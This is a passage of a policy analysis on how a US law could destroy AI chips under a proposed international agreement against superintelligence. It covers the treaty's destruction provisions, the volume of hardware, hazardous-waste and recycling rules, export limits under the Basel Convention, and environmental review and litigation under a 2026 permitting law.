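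Senator Bernie Sanders's superintelligence bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, so it could eventually lead to a treaty that covers hardware. But it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In March, Sanders had introduced another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centers but is not aimed at chips already in use.

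### The draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed proposal, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans. The United States and China would lead the agreement and verify each other's compliance. When Scher and colleagues republished the proposal in July 2026, they still thought the political will for it did not exist.

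The draft measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. It covers any group of chips with more power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares this to the computing cluster of a well-funded university lab.

An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, counts chips together if they are in the same place or linked by fast connections. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building would total exactly 16 chips and stay outside the rules, but adding a third server would bring all three under the rules.

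Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing AI models. Large data centers could stay where they are if inspectors could monitor them. Smaller clusters would have to move, which might require new data-center capacity.

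The draft provides for destruction in three situations.

| Situation | What the country must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A chip is broken, surplus or retired | Treat it as a working chip until an international body certifies its destruction | No fixed limit |
| A country violates the agreement | Give up AI hardware if the agreement's governing council requires it | Not specified |
| A country withdraws | Send its covered clusters and chip-making equipment abroad to approved control, or make them permanently inoperable | 12 months |

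The rule on retired chips would probably matter most for a US law. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so the rule would eventually cover most of today's stock. Chips would be destroyed steadily as they were retired, without a single national deadline like the one Congress set for chemical weapons.

A country that violated or withdrew from the agreement could have far more chips to destroy at once, but it might refuse to cooperate. The draft allows other countries to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware. Hardware destroyed in a strike would not go through a permitting process.

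### The case for destroying more

A stricter treaty could order countries to destroy working chips from the start. This would be the closest equivalent to the 1985 chemical weapons law.

The main argument for destroying the chips, according to Scher and colleagues, is that a country with intact chips could abandon the agreement and quickly start building superintelligence, leaving others little time to stop it. If countries had dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

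They chose the more permissive design because they wanted to preserve the benefits of existing AI and thought it was more politically realistic. They also expect strong verification to be enough if it is backed by a willingness to enforce the rules. But they concede that existing chips have limited security features, and they think monitored facilities are currently the only feasible alternative to destroying all existing stockpiles. If inspections proved unreliable, the case for destruction would be much stronger.

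Other controls might make destruction less necessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry of chip owners and locations, and chips designed to run AI models but not to train them. Many such chips could probably still be adapted for training, so manufacturers would have to design new ones that were much worse at it. Neither option deals with powerful chips that their owners hide.

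Scher and colleagues also discuss switches that would let one country permanently shut off another's chips. They cite an estimate that secure controls of this kind would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. Physical destruction would therefore be more dependable for a treaty signed soon.

### Which parts would have to go?

Congress would need to decide how much of a data center the law covers. An AI chip contains a processor and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory made mostly by two or three companies. Manufacturers package these parts together and install the chips in servers, which also need networking equipment, power supplies and cooling.

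In the earlier draft, "AI chips" means the specialized processors, while "AI hardware" also includes the networking, power and cooling equipment. The draft's rule on retired chips covers only the chips, but its penalty for a violation covers AI hardware in general. A US law that used the term "AI chips" would leave most of the server intact, whereas "AI hardware" would create much more waste, including equipment useful for ordinary computing.

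Congress could avoid some disputes by listing the chips individually. The draft already requires a register with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty similarly listed by name the warships to be scrapped.

Ownership would also be a problem, because private companies own many of the chips, whereas the Army owned the chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes. The Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. A million new H100s would cost about $31 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, though used chips should cost less. Without adjusting for inflation, $31 billion is more than the $25 billion that GAO estimated in 2003 for the whole chemical weapons program.

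### Disabling a chip and disposing of the scrap

Under the 1985 law, the Army had to make a chemical weapon harmless as well as unusable. The draft AI agreement requires a country only to destroy a chip or make it permanently inoperable. The country must use an approved method, under supervision and with a certificate. Domestic waste law largely governs what happens to the scrap.

Environmental permits could be less of a threat to a treaty deadline if workers could disable chips at the data center, because the government could then meet the deadline first and dispose of the scrap later. The Army could not do this with a shell full of mustard agent. But the advantage would disappear if disabling the chips itself required a waste permit, or if a chip counted as destroyed under the treaty or the statute only after final disposal.

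Neither version of the draft names a destruction method, and both leave the details to an annex that does not yet exist. But Scher and colleagues want governments to buy broken chips so that nobody can repair them and use them in secret, and they would ban salvaging or reselling parts without permission. Unplugging a chip or cutting its connectors would therefore not be enough, because a repair shop might get it working again.

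Drilling could destroy the processor but miss the memory, which someone might then remove and reuse. Crushing could also leave whole components intact. Shredding would be more reliable if the pieces were smaller than any usable part, so the annex would need to set a maximum size. Smelting would leave no working circuits, but it would disable and dispose of the chips in one process, so any delay in licensing the smelter would also delay the work the treaty requires. It would probably be fastest to shred the chips on site and send the fragments to a smelter later.

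The draft bans salvage without defining it, so a recycler might need international approval to recover metal from shredded chips. A ban on reusing components makes sense, but raw metal can't perform calculations. An explicit exception for raw metal would remove a possible conflict with rules that encourage recycling.

The United States would also have less control over the destruction method than it had with chemical weapons. The international body would approve the methods, and China, as a member of the governing council, could veto its decisions. US regulators might then have to license a method that neither they nor the company had chosen. Congress could reduce this risk by asking for several approved methods, so a company could choose one that its state already allows.

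### How much hardware would there be?

The following example uses one million H100 chips, the number in ten data centers with 100,000 chips each. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers alone have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, so the US total is very likely higher. The example assumes round weights of 1 kilogram for a chip removed from its server and 10 kilograms for a chip with its share of the server.

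| | Chips only | Complete servers |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed weight per chip | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Total for one million chips | 1,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| Daily amount to finish in 12 months | 2.7 tonnes | 27 tonnes |

The totals rise in proportion to the number of chips. Under these assumptions, five million chips would produce 50,000 tonnes, or 5,000 tonnes if the chips were removed first, which would take more labor.

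On these assumptions, a million chips with their servers would weigh about a third as much as the agent in the chemical stockpile, not counting the metal shells around much of it. The chemical program was difficult mainly because the agent was dangerous to people, so weight is a poor guide to how long each job would take.

The number of items may be a better guide. To destroy a million chips in a year, workers would have to process about 2,740 a day, or 342 eight-chip servers. That is close to the 345 projectiles a day that Pueblo's main plant averaged in late 2019. Servers contain no explosives or mustard agent, and workers could process them at many sites at once, so the same rate should be much easier to reach.

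Verifying the destruction could take longer than physically destroying the chips. The draft forbids countries from destroying chips without oversight and requires a record of the destruction. If inspectors had to match every chip to a serial number, a shortage of inspectors could delay the work even if every environmental permit had been granted.

### The danger of waiting

Stored chemical weapons were deteriorating and could kill people by accident, whereas a stored AI chip is dangerous only if someone uses it. A guard could steal it, a company could hide it, or a government could switch a whole facility back on. The draft therefore requires owners to power off any chips that inspectors cannot adequately monitor, and inspectors would have to keep checking that those chips stay off.

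The danger depends heavily on how many chips someone diverts. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, slightly fewer than developers used to train some of the leading models of mid-2025. Scher and colleagues calculated how long different clusters would need to reach that limit.

| H100 chips diverted | Time to reach the banned level |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
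| 100 | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | Less than 3 hours |

The figures are calculated for chips running at half their maximum speed. On these figures, a few stolen chips would probably pose little immediate risk, but a large, intact data center could exceed the limit before other countries had time to react. A destruction law could therefore cut most of the risk early by starting with the largest clusters, as the Army gave priority to the sarin at Tooele.

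Chips could become more dangerous while they wait to be destroyed. Better training methods have cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability by about two-thirds each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued for three years, 16 chips could do work that now takes about 430. The draft would restrict research into such methods, but secret research could continue. If it did, chips stored during a long permit dispute would become more useful to a thief every year.

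## Which hazardous-waste and e-waste rules would destroying chips trigger?

Under current federal rules, the government could probably shred AI chips and send the fragments to a metal smelter without a hazardous-waste permit, because the EPA exempts most scrap metal and circuit boards sent for recycling. Every chemical weapons incinerator needed such a permit. Burying or burning the chips could trigger the hazardous-waste rules, and some states have stricter rules.

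The main federal provisions are in eCFR's *Subpart A—General*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, here as of 6 August 2026. Four questions decide how they apply to a chip:

1. Has anyone discarded the chip? If not, it is still a product and the waste rules do not apply.
2. Will someone recover metal from it? If so, it probably qualifies for a recycling exemption, and the recycler does not need a hazardous-waste permit.
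3. If nobody will recycle it, does it fail the federal toxicity test? A chip that passes is ordinary waste, which the states regulate.
4. If it fails, who will store, treat or bury it, and for how long? The answer determines who needs a permit.

### When does a chip become waste?

A material becomes "solid waste" when someone discards it. Under eCFR's *Definition of solid waste*, discarding includes disposing of the material, burning it, storing it before doing either, or recycling it in certain ways.

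A chip running in a data center is not waste. A chip that its owner has switched off and kept under inspection probably isn't either, because the owner might be allowed to use it again. But if the owner sets the chip aside for a landfill or incinerator, it becomes waste at once, even if it still works.

How the rules classify a working chip sent for recycling is less clear. The EPA defines a "spent material" as one that contamination has made unfit for its purpose, which does not describe a working chip. Scrap metal fits better, because it includes soldered or bolted metal pieces that are "worn or superfluous", and a chip that nobody may legally use is arguably superfluous.

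Unused chips in a warehouse may trigger even fewer rules. J. J. Keller's *CRTs and circuit boards*, a guide for companies, treats whole unused circuit boards as unregulated products. That would not help an owner who sent the chips to a landfill.

Colorado and the Army argued for years over whether usable mustard shells were waste, and the courts never decided. The EPA has a separate rule on when a military munition becomes waste, but none for chips. Congress could avoid a similar argument by stating in the law when a surrendered chip becomes waste.

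### Would a server fail the toxicity test?

The federal test imitates rain seeping through a household landfill. A laboratory breaks the waste into pieces smaller than 9.5 millimeters, mixes them with dilute acetic acid and measures what dissolves. The waste is hazardous if the liquid contains at least 5.0 milligrams of lead per liter, according to eCFR's *Toxicity characteristic*. The limit is also 5.0 for chromium and silver, 1.0 for cadmium and 0.2 for mercury. The rule sets no limit for copper, which makes up much of the metal in a circuit board.

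The laboratory uses 20 liters of liquid for each kilogram of solid waste, so a sample fails for lead only if at least 100 milligrams of it dissolve from each kilogram. At the weights assumed earlier, an eight-chip server weighs 80 kilograms, so about 8 grams of lead would have to dissolve from the server for it to fail.

Older electronics often failed the test. In 2004, University of Florida researchers reported lead above the limit in several types of discarded computer equipment. Manufacturers have since largely switched to lead-free solder because the European Union restricted lead in electronics from 2006. But the EU has allowed exceptions, including one for the solder that attaches very large processors to their packaging. AI chips are among the largest processors, so a new server could pass or fail depending on the model.

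The result also depends on how the laboratory takes its sample. Grinding up a whole server gives a lower lead concentration than testing only the boards, because the steel case dilutes the lead. *EPA Seeks Input on Potentially Important Changes to "SW-846" Waste Sampling* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 the EPA asked for advice on revising its test methods and gave electronic devices as an example of waste that is hard to sample. The article also mentions cases in which different sampling methods produced widely different results for products with many components.

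The EPA also asked whether to set a minimum particle size, since small pieces expose more surface to the acid and may artificially raise the result. This could matter for chips because a treaty might require shredding them so finely that nobody could reuse the parts, which could push the scrap over the lead limit.

### The recycling exemptions

The toxicity test matters much less if the chips go to a recycler. Scrap metal on its way to recycling is exempt from the permit rules even if it would fail the test. An EPA decision checklist (2023) confirms that this exemption covers scrap metal that still counts as solid waste.

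Whole circuit boards generally qualify as scrap metal. In May 1997, the EPA said that boards with mercury switches or lithium batteries did not qualify, because neither liquid mercury nor batteries fit the definition. An electronics trade group objected, and in its reply that August the EPA accepted whole boards with minimal amounts of mercury and batteries if the packaging kept metals from escaping (Cotsworth 1997, *CLARIFICATION OF REGULATORY STATUS OF WHOLE CIRCUIT BOARDS*).

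Shredded boards have their own exclusion. They are not solid waste at all if the recycler meets two conditions:

- The boards are in containers that prevent leaks until someone recovers the metal.
- They contain no mercury switches, mercury relays, nickel-cadmium batteries or lithium batteries.

The battery condition would be easy to overlook. A server's main board usually has a small lithium battery that powers its clock, and the shredded boards would qualify for the exclusion only if workers removed the battery first. Removing the batteries would be a small job at the earlier rate of 342 servers a day.

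The recycling must also be real. Anyone who claims an exemption must show, with documents such as contracts, that the material has a known market or destination. MIRI's draft agreement bans salvage to stop people from reusing chips, but it does not define the term. If the ban covered raw metal, no recycling would be lawful and the exemption would not apply. Destroying the chips could then face the permit delays that recycling would have avoided.

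Long storage could also weaken the claim. Under the EPA's general test for "speculative accumulation", the holder must recycle or send away, by the end of each calendar year, at least 75 percent of the material it had at the start of that year. The EPA can grant exceptions case by case under eCFR's *Non-waste determinations and variances from classification as a solid waste*. Slow treaty inspections might make an exception necessary.

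### One server, three routes

The table follows one eight-chip server after workers have removed its batteries.

| Route | If the server fails the toxicity test | If it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Shredding and metal recovery | No hazardous-waste permit, if the recycler meets the conditions above | No hazardous-waste permit |
| Landfill | A landfill with a hazardous-waste permit | An ordinary landfill, under state rules |
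| Incineration | An incinerator with a hazardous-waste permit | An ordinary waste incinerator, under state and air-pollution rules |

If the chips were recycled, workers could shred the server at the data center, pack the boards in closed containers and truck them to a smelter. The smelter would have to manage its slag and dust, which may be hazardous.

If a shipment did not qualify as scrap metal or shredded boards, recycling it would usually remain exempt, but storing it beforehand could require a permit. Recyclers might avoid needing one by processing each delivery as it arrived.

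The landfill route is slower because a treatment company would normally have to reduce the lead that dissolves in the test to 0.75 milligrams per liter before burial, below the 5.0 that makes the waste hazardous. The data center could avoid needing a permit by shipping the waste within 90 days. That limit applies to any site that produces at least 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, or 13 of these servers. EPA policy has long let such sites treat their own waste in containers during the 90 days, as long as they don't use heat. Workers could therefore crush or shred the chips without a permit even if the scrap was going to a landfill, unless state rules were stricter.

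Each shipment of hazardous waste also needs a tracking document called a manifest. In March 2026 the EPA proposed to stop accepting paper manifests two years after it issues a final rule, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA Proposes To Eliminate Paper Hazardous Waste Manifests* (2026). Fewer than 1 percent of manifests are now fully electronic, so a large destruction program could coincide with a difficult changeover. Exempt scrap would not need a manifest.

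Incineration is the worst of the three. Burning a server destroys the plastic but leaves the metals, which end up in the ash or the pollution filters and may still be hazardous. Federal rules also restrict burning waste that is hazardous because of its metals, although circuit boards probably contain enough plastic resin to qualify for an exception. An existing incinerator might need a permit change to accept the boards. A new one would go through the same permit process and trial burns as the plant at Umatilla.

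Even if the chips were landfilled or incinerated, the government could send them to any existing site with the right permit and enough room, which the Army could not do with its chemical weapons.

A rule that the EPA proposed on 27 November 2026 could affect the choice of site, because it would require hazardous-waste facilities applying for permits to document every exemption they claim. The EPA expects more complete applications to shorten reviews. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes Broad-Ranging “Technical” Changes To The RCRA Hazardous Waste Regulations* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts that the extra paperwork could lengthen them instead. A scrap yard with no hazardous-waste permit would avoid this paperwork because it would have no application to file.

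### Batteries

Batteries are the part of a data center most likely to count as hazardous waste. The EPA considers most lithium-ion batteries hazardous because they can catch fire or react violently. A law covering only chips would cover few batteries, but a law covering all "AI hardware" could include the servers' large backup batteries.

Federal rules treat batteries as "universal waste", a category of common hazardous waste with simpler requirements. A business can generally store them for up to a year without a permit. It can also remove them from equipment, as long as it does not break open the cells.

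The recycler faces a stricter rule, because a site that stores batteries before recycling them can need a full storage permit. Companies therefore store the batteries at a separate site and deliver them just in time for processing. On 15 September 2026 the House passed a bill, H.R. 9615, that would let recyclers store lithium-ion batteries on site under the simpler rules. National Law Review's *U.S. House of Representatives Passes Three Bipartisan Bills to Promote Recovery* argues that the present arrangement has no environmental benefit, but a lawyer at the firm that wrote it helped to shape the bill. *House passes trio of waste bills, including lithium-ion battery updates* (Rosengren, 2026) links the bill to the Trump administration's interest in domestic supplies of critical minerals.

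The bill would also give the EPA 18 months to write new rules for lithium-ion batteries, and these would override state law. The EPA was already working on its own rule. It wants a separate category for lithium batteries, partly because they have caused fires at waste sites, according to its *Improving Recycling and Management of Renewable Energy Wastes*.

That work is late. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Moving Forward Soon with Rulemaking* reported that the agency planned to propose the rule in February 2026 and finish it in August 2027. By mid-September 2026 it apparently had not sent a proposal to the White House for review. In November, Quinn's *Lithium-ion batteries, solar panels could spark RCRA recycling updates* (2026) still described the changes as a possibility. A chip destruction law passed soon would therefore probably start under the existing battery rules.

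### Who is responsible for the waste?

A waste "generator" is the person whose actions produce hazardous waste or first make it subject to the rules. eCFR's *Subpart C—Characteristics of Hazardous Waste* notes that the generator must determine whether the waste is hazardous. The generator must also store and ship hazardous waste correctly.

If the government compelled a company to surrender its chips, both could fit the definition of a hazardous-waste generator, because the company would remove the servers on the government's orders. When parties in other industries have shared responsibility, the EPA has held them all liable while encouraging them to choose one to do the paperwork. For chips, the government and the company could settle who does it by contract. If the government took ownership first and its own contractor removed the servers, the government would more naturally count as the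 generator. States could then enforce their hazardous-waste rules against it, because Congress has waived the federal government's immunity.

The EPA's rule for recalled car airbags is a possible model for chip destruction. Defective airbags can explode and injure people, so repair shops have little choice about removing them. A shop may hold up to 250 airbags for up to 180 days without following the usual hazardous-waste rules. It has to label them, keep shipping records and send them directly to an approved facility, which then becomes the generator of the waste under those rules. The EPA prohibits anyone from putting the recalled airbags back into cars.

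A similar rule for chips would move most of the paperwork from hundreds of owners to a few collection sites. The EPA might also be able to issue it quickly, since it put the airbag rule into effect in 2018 without first taking public comments. But states with their own hazardous-waste programs don't have to adopt a federal rule that is more lenient than theirs.

### Superfund liability

Under the Superfund law, anyone who arranges for the disposal of a hazardous substance may later have to pay to clean up the site where it ends up, even if the shipment was lawful and they were not careless. A court can make one company pay for pollution that others helped cause. The law covers copper as well as lead, so a server can create liability even if it passes the toxicity test.

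In 1999 Congress exempted many people who send material for recycling. The exemption covers scrap metal and batteries, and its definition of scrap metal closely follows the EPA's. To qualify, the sender must show, among other things, that the material had a market and could replace new raw material. The sender must also take reasonable care to check that the recycler obeys environmental law.

It's less clear whether shredded circuit boards qualify for the Superfund exemption, which does not mention circuit boards. The EPA treats whole used boards as scrap metal but handles shredded ones under a separate rule. A company might therefore prefer to ship boards whole, while a treaty inspector would want them shredded first. The exemption would not protect a sender who had good reason to think the recycler would incinerate the material instead.

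Superfund does not require a permit, so it would not directly delay the work. But companies might refuse to hand over or accept chips until they knew who would pay for any future cleanup. The government could prevent this by taking ownership of the chips and agreeing to cover the liability.

### State e-waste laws

Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia have laws that make manufacturers pay for or organize electronics recycling, according to an EPA count reported in Mondaq's *EPA Publishes Battery Recycling Best Practices Report, Federal EPR Framework To Follow*. Sixteen of these states have laws for electronics only, while the other eight and the District also cover batteries. Two more states have laws for batteries only.

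Most of these laws would probably not affect an AI data center. They typically cover televisions, monitors, laptops and printers from households, schools and small businesses. New York's law is broader and includes businesses and "small-scale servers". But it defines these servers as machines built much like desktop computers, so it would not normally cover rack-mounted AI servers.

The laws also deal mainly with who pays for recycling. They seldom require a permit for each batch, and where they ban electronics from landfills, recycling the chips would satisfy the ban. State hazardous-waste rules could have a larger effect.

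California's rules are the clearest example. Besides applying the federal test, the state limits the total concentration of certain metals in a waste, whether or not they would dissolve. The limit for copper, which the federal test does not cover, is 2,500 milligrams per kilogram. An 80-kilogram server would exceed it with more than 200 grams of copper, and the wiring, circuit boards and heat sinks almost certainly contain more than that.

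Many servers that are not hazardous under federal law could therefore be hazardous in California. The state reduces the burden by letting businesses handle discarded electronics as universal waste. A recycler can often dismantle or shred them without a full permit if it notifies the state in advance and follows its conditions. A government contractor would need to allow time for these steps, but far less than the Army needed for an incinerator.

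California also has battery laws. The governor signed changes to one of them on 20 September 2026, including longer record-keeping and new inspection powers, according to National Law Review's *Amended California Battery EPR Bill Now Law*. That law concerns loose batteries, so it could apply to batteries workers remove from servers, if it covers their type. Another law adds a fee to the sale of products with built-in batteries, which would not affect their destruction.

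If California or another state made its rules much stricter, the federal government might argue that they conflicted with the destruction law, as it did at Pueblo. It would have a weaker case if the chips could legally go to a recycler in another state.

### Air permits

Shredders release metal dust, and smelters can release lead and dioxins, so both usually need Clean Air Act permits even when they don't need hazardous-waste permits.

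A shredder with good dust filters would probably count as a small source of pollution. An existing scrap yard would already have any permit its state required, though the permit might limit how much or what kind of material it could process. Capacity should not be a serious obstacle. The earlier example of a million chips with their servers came to 27 tonnes a day, and a large car shredder can handle more than that in an hour. But the shredded pieces might be too coarse for the treaty, so the scrap could need a second pass through a finer machine.

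The state might exempt a new shredder at a data center, cover it with a standard permit or review it individually. Using mobile shredders that already have permits could save time, but the operator would need to check that each state accepted their permits.

Smelters face stricter rules because a new plant that recovers metal from scrap can count as a major source of air pollution if it could release 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The operator then needs an air permit before construction, and regulators have up to a year to decide once the application is complete. However, the Clean Air Act's special rules for waste incinerators don't apply to smelters that burn waste mainly to recover metal.

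Building a smelter would still take years, so a treaty with a short deadline would have to rely on existing smelters. Only a few plants in the world recover copper and precious metals from circuit boards on a large scale, and several of the best known are in Canada and Europe.

### Sending chips abroad

Exports raise a problem that a US statute alone cannot solve. Almost every country belongs to the Basel Convention, a treaty on the international movement of waste. The United States signed it in 1990 but never ratified it.

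Since 1 January 2025, the Basel Convention has covered both hazardous and non-hazardous electronic waste. This includes circuit boards and many of the fragments left after shredding. The exporting country must notify the importing country and any countries along the route, and wait for their written consent.

The effect is stricter for the United States, which is not a member of the convention, because members may not trade covered waste with a non-member unless they have a separate agreement. A US company could therefore hold shredded boards that are not waste under federal law but that another country could not legally accept.

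The convention's definition of waste makes this more likely. It includes objects that national law requires someone to dispose of, and it counts metal recovery as a form of disposal. A working chip could therefore become waste under the convention as soon as a chip destruction law applied to it. Chips sent abroad for continued use in a monitored data center would probably not be waste. This distinction matters for the draft AI agreement, which would let a withdrawing country send its chips abroad instead of disabling them.

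Recycling is an exception. An agreement among members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that includes the United States, allows trade in waste for recovery and could cover shipments to smelters in Canada, Germany or Japan. But the OECD countries did not agree on how to adopt the 2025 changes, so each sets its own controls on non-hazardous electronic waste. An exporter would have to check each country's rules.

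China is not in the OECD and has banned imports of solid waste, so the United States could not easily send chips there for destruction. If both governments wanted to watch each other's chips being shredded, they could send inspectors to each other's sites instead of using one facility.

The AI agreement could also solve the problem by including an annex on chip scrap. The Basel Convention lets its members make separate waste agreements with non-members if those agreements protect the environment to a similar standard, and the annex could serve as one. The negotiators would have to write it before the period allowed for destruction began.

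## Which environmental reviews and site permits would be needed, and who could sue?

A federal program to destroy AI chips would probably need some environmental study under NEPA, unless Congress left the agency no choice about where and how to do the work. But under a law President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, opponents who sue can no longer halt a federal project just because the study was inadequate. Moving chips into monitored buildings could cause longer delays than shredding them, because new data centers need power, air permits and local approval.

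### When does destroying chips require a federal study?

NEPA applies to a "major Federal action", which since 2023 has meant an action that the agency determines is subject to substantial federal control and responsibility. Courts also ask whether the project is federal, whether it receives significant federal money, and whether a private party must wait for an agency to act, according to *State of Maryland v. Markwayne Mullin et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026), a ruling on a planned detention center.

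If the government took the chips and paid a contractor to shred them, the work would clearly be federal. It would be less clearly federal if a statute ordered companies to shred their own chips and an agency only collected the certificates. The December law helps companies argue that such work is not federal, because it excludes non-federal projects whose outcome the government cannot control.

Even for a federal project, an agency can skip the environmental study if preparing one would "clearly and fundamentally conflict" with another law, or if the action is nondiscretionary and the agency has no authority to consider environmental factors. Destruction under a chip law might qualify, depending on how much Congress left for the agency to decide.

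| What the statute fixes | Would NEPA apply? |
|---|---|
| The chips, deadline, method and place | Probably not, because the agency has almost nothing left to decide |
| The chips and deadline only | Probably, but only to the choice of method and place |
| The chips and deadline, with a duty to protect the environment | Almost certainly, because the agency must consider environmental effects |

The 1985 chemical weapons law was closest to the last row because it required "maximum protection for the environment". Similar wording in a chip law could make NEPA apply, even if the sponsors meant only to reassure the public.

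The exemption for conflicting laws would be harder to rely on. An agency can take two years to complete a full EIS, while the draft AI agreement gives a withdrawing country 12 months to disable or export its chips. The agency could argue that it cannot complete an EIS and still meet the 12-month deadline. But two years is a maximum, so a judge might ask why the agency could not write a shorter study in time.

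### How long would the study take?

Congress set page limits and deadlines for the two main kinds of study in 2023.

| Type of review | When an agency uses it | Page limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action belongs to a type that normally has no significant effect | None | None |
| Environmental assessment (EA) | A significant effect is unlikely or unknown | 75 | 1 year |
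| EIS | A significant effect is reasonably foreseeable | 150 | 2 years |

These limits are strict by past standards. Reviews often ran to nearly 600 pages and took nearly five years, according to a study cited in the Associated Press' *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025).

Shredding chips at a working recycling plant would probably qualify for a categorical exclusion or need only an environmental assessment. A new smelter would be more likely to need an environmental impact statement. The agency could also write one study for the whole program, as the Army did in 1988, and rely on it for individual sites. The December law lets agencies reuse such a study for ten years instead of five, unless circumstances have changed substantially.

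The Supreme Court made these studies easier to defend in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided 8–0 on 29 May 2025. The case concerned a new 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. The Court held that judges owe agencies substantial deference, and that the agency did not have to study separate projects upstream and downstream of the line (ELR, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). It also reaffirmed that an agency need not analyze effects it has no authority to prevent (Perkins Coie, *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*).

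An agency that shredded chips in Texas could therefore argue that it did not have to study pollution from a commercial smelter in another state. The argument would be weaker if the agency had hired the smelter for the program, because the smelting would then be part of the same project.

Agencies also have more freedom over procedure. For decades the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, published NEPA regulations that applied across agencies. It withdrew them in February 2025 and finalized the withdrawal in January 2026, so each agency now relies on its own procedures. Congress could affect the pace of review by choosing which department runs the program, since departments have different lists of exclusions.

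### Four detention warehouses in 2026

A hurried chip destruction site would closely resemble recent federal plans to turn warehouses into immigration detention centers, because in both cases an agency under pressure would take an existing building and try to start work quickly.

On 16 January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) bought a warehouse near Williamsport, Maryland. It planned to hold up to 542 people there, although the building had four toilets and two water fountains. DHS had completed a form that applied three categorical exclusions to the project, apparently only hours before the purchase.

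Maryland sued on 23 February. Judge Brendan Hurson issued an emergency order on 11 March, the day after the state asked for it, without first hearing from the government. On 15 April he replaced it with a preliminary injunction, finding that DHS had probably broken NEPA and that all four parts of the injunction test favored the state. His main environmental concern was the likely strain on local sewers. He allowed limited work, such as a fence and heating repairs, according to WTOP's *Judge extends pause on work to turn Maryland warehouse into immigrant detention* (2026).

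Wriston (2026) reported in *BAAJA would weaken the law that has stalled warehouse detention camps* that two similar projects stopped by agreement or court order.

| Site | Lawsuit | What stopped the conversion | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsport, Maryland | 23 February | Emergency order on 11 March, then an injunction | Waiting for a new EA |
| Roxbury, New Jersey | 20 March | Agreement of 12 May | Waiting for an EA |
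| Surprise, Arizona | 24 April | Order of 8 July | Draft EA found no significant effect |

San Antonio sued over a fourth warehouse on 13 October.

By mid-November the Williamsport project had been stopped for eight months, while no federal judge in the chemical weapons cases had ever halted work. Preparation explains much of the difference. The Army had published full studies of incineration before it built its plants, whereas the government's lawyers in Maryland effectively conceded that their project needed more review. An agency with a few months to destroy a million chips might be tempted to start with too little review, as DHS did.

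### The permitting law of December 2026

In December 2025 the House voted 221 to 196 to pass the SPEED Act, which would have shortened environmental reviews and restricted court challenges. It did not become law in that form. Senate negotiators wrote a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which the Senate passed on 19 November 2026 and the House on 1 December.

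The table compares the old and new rules for NEPA lawsuits. Its description of the new rules is based mainly on Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) and National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*.

| | Before BAAJA | Lawsuits filed under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Six years | 150 days |
| First court | Usually a district court | The appeals court for the project's region |
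| Who can sue | Anyone who meets the ordinary standing test | Someone who alleges "direct harm" and raised the issue in any comment period |
| Remedy for a NEPA violation | The judge could cancel the decision or stop the work | The agency gets up to 180 days to correct the study, and work can continue |
| Preliminary injunction | A likely NEPA violation could be enough | The plaintiff must show a likely violation of another federal law, apart from historic preservation law |

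BAAJA mainly covers energy and infrastructure, but Wriston concluded that it would also apply to future suits over the detention warehouses. By the same reading, it would probably cover a federal shredding site, though no court has yet interpreted the law.

Sambhav Sankar of Earthjustice, an environmental law group, argued in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (2026) that the law would be almost impossible to enforce without real court remedies. Seventeen state attorneys general also raised legal concerns. C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group that supported the bill, commissioned a law firm to analyze those concerns and accepted that the states had raised "hard questions".

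Sankar's objection is especially strong for a short project. If an agency shredded its chips in five months, it could finish before the 180 days for correcting the study ended, so a plaintiff could win without changing anything at the site. The agency would still have a legal duty to do the study, but it would face few consequences in court for doing it badly.

Some delay would remain because an agency that follows the law still has to write the EA or EIS before it acts. BAAJA keeps the one-year limit for an EA and the two-year limit for an EIS. Project sponsors can now sue an agency that misses these deadlines, so some future lawsuits may be meant to speed a project up, as Colorado's was at Pueblo.

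BAAJA also does not require agencies to take public comments on a draft EIS, which CEQ's rules had required. The public can still comment, for up to 75 days, when an agency announces that it will prepare an EIS.

### Permits for moving chips into monitored sites

Under the draft AI agreement, the clusters that would have to move are mainly smaller ones, and their owners would have 120 days to move them. If existing data centers had enough room for them, the owners might need no new environmental permits.

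If they had to build, 120 days would almost certainly be too short. The operator of a new data center typically needs:

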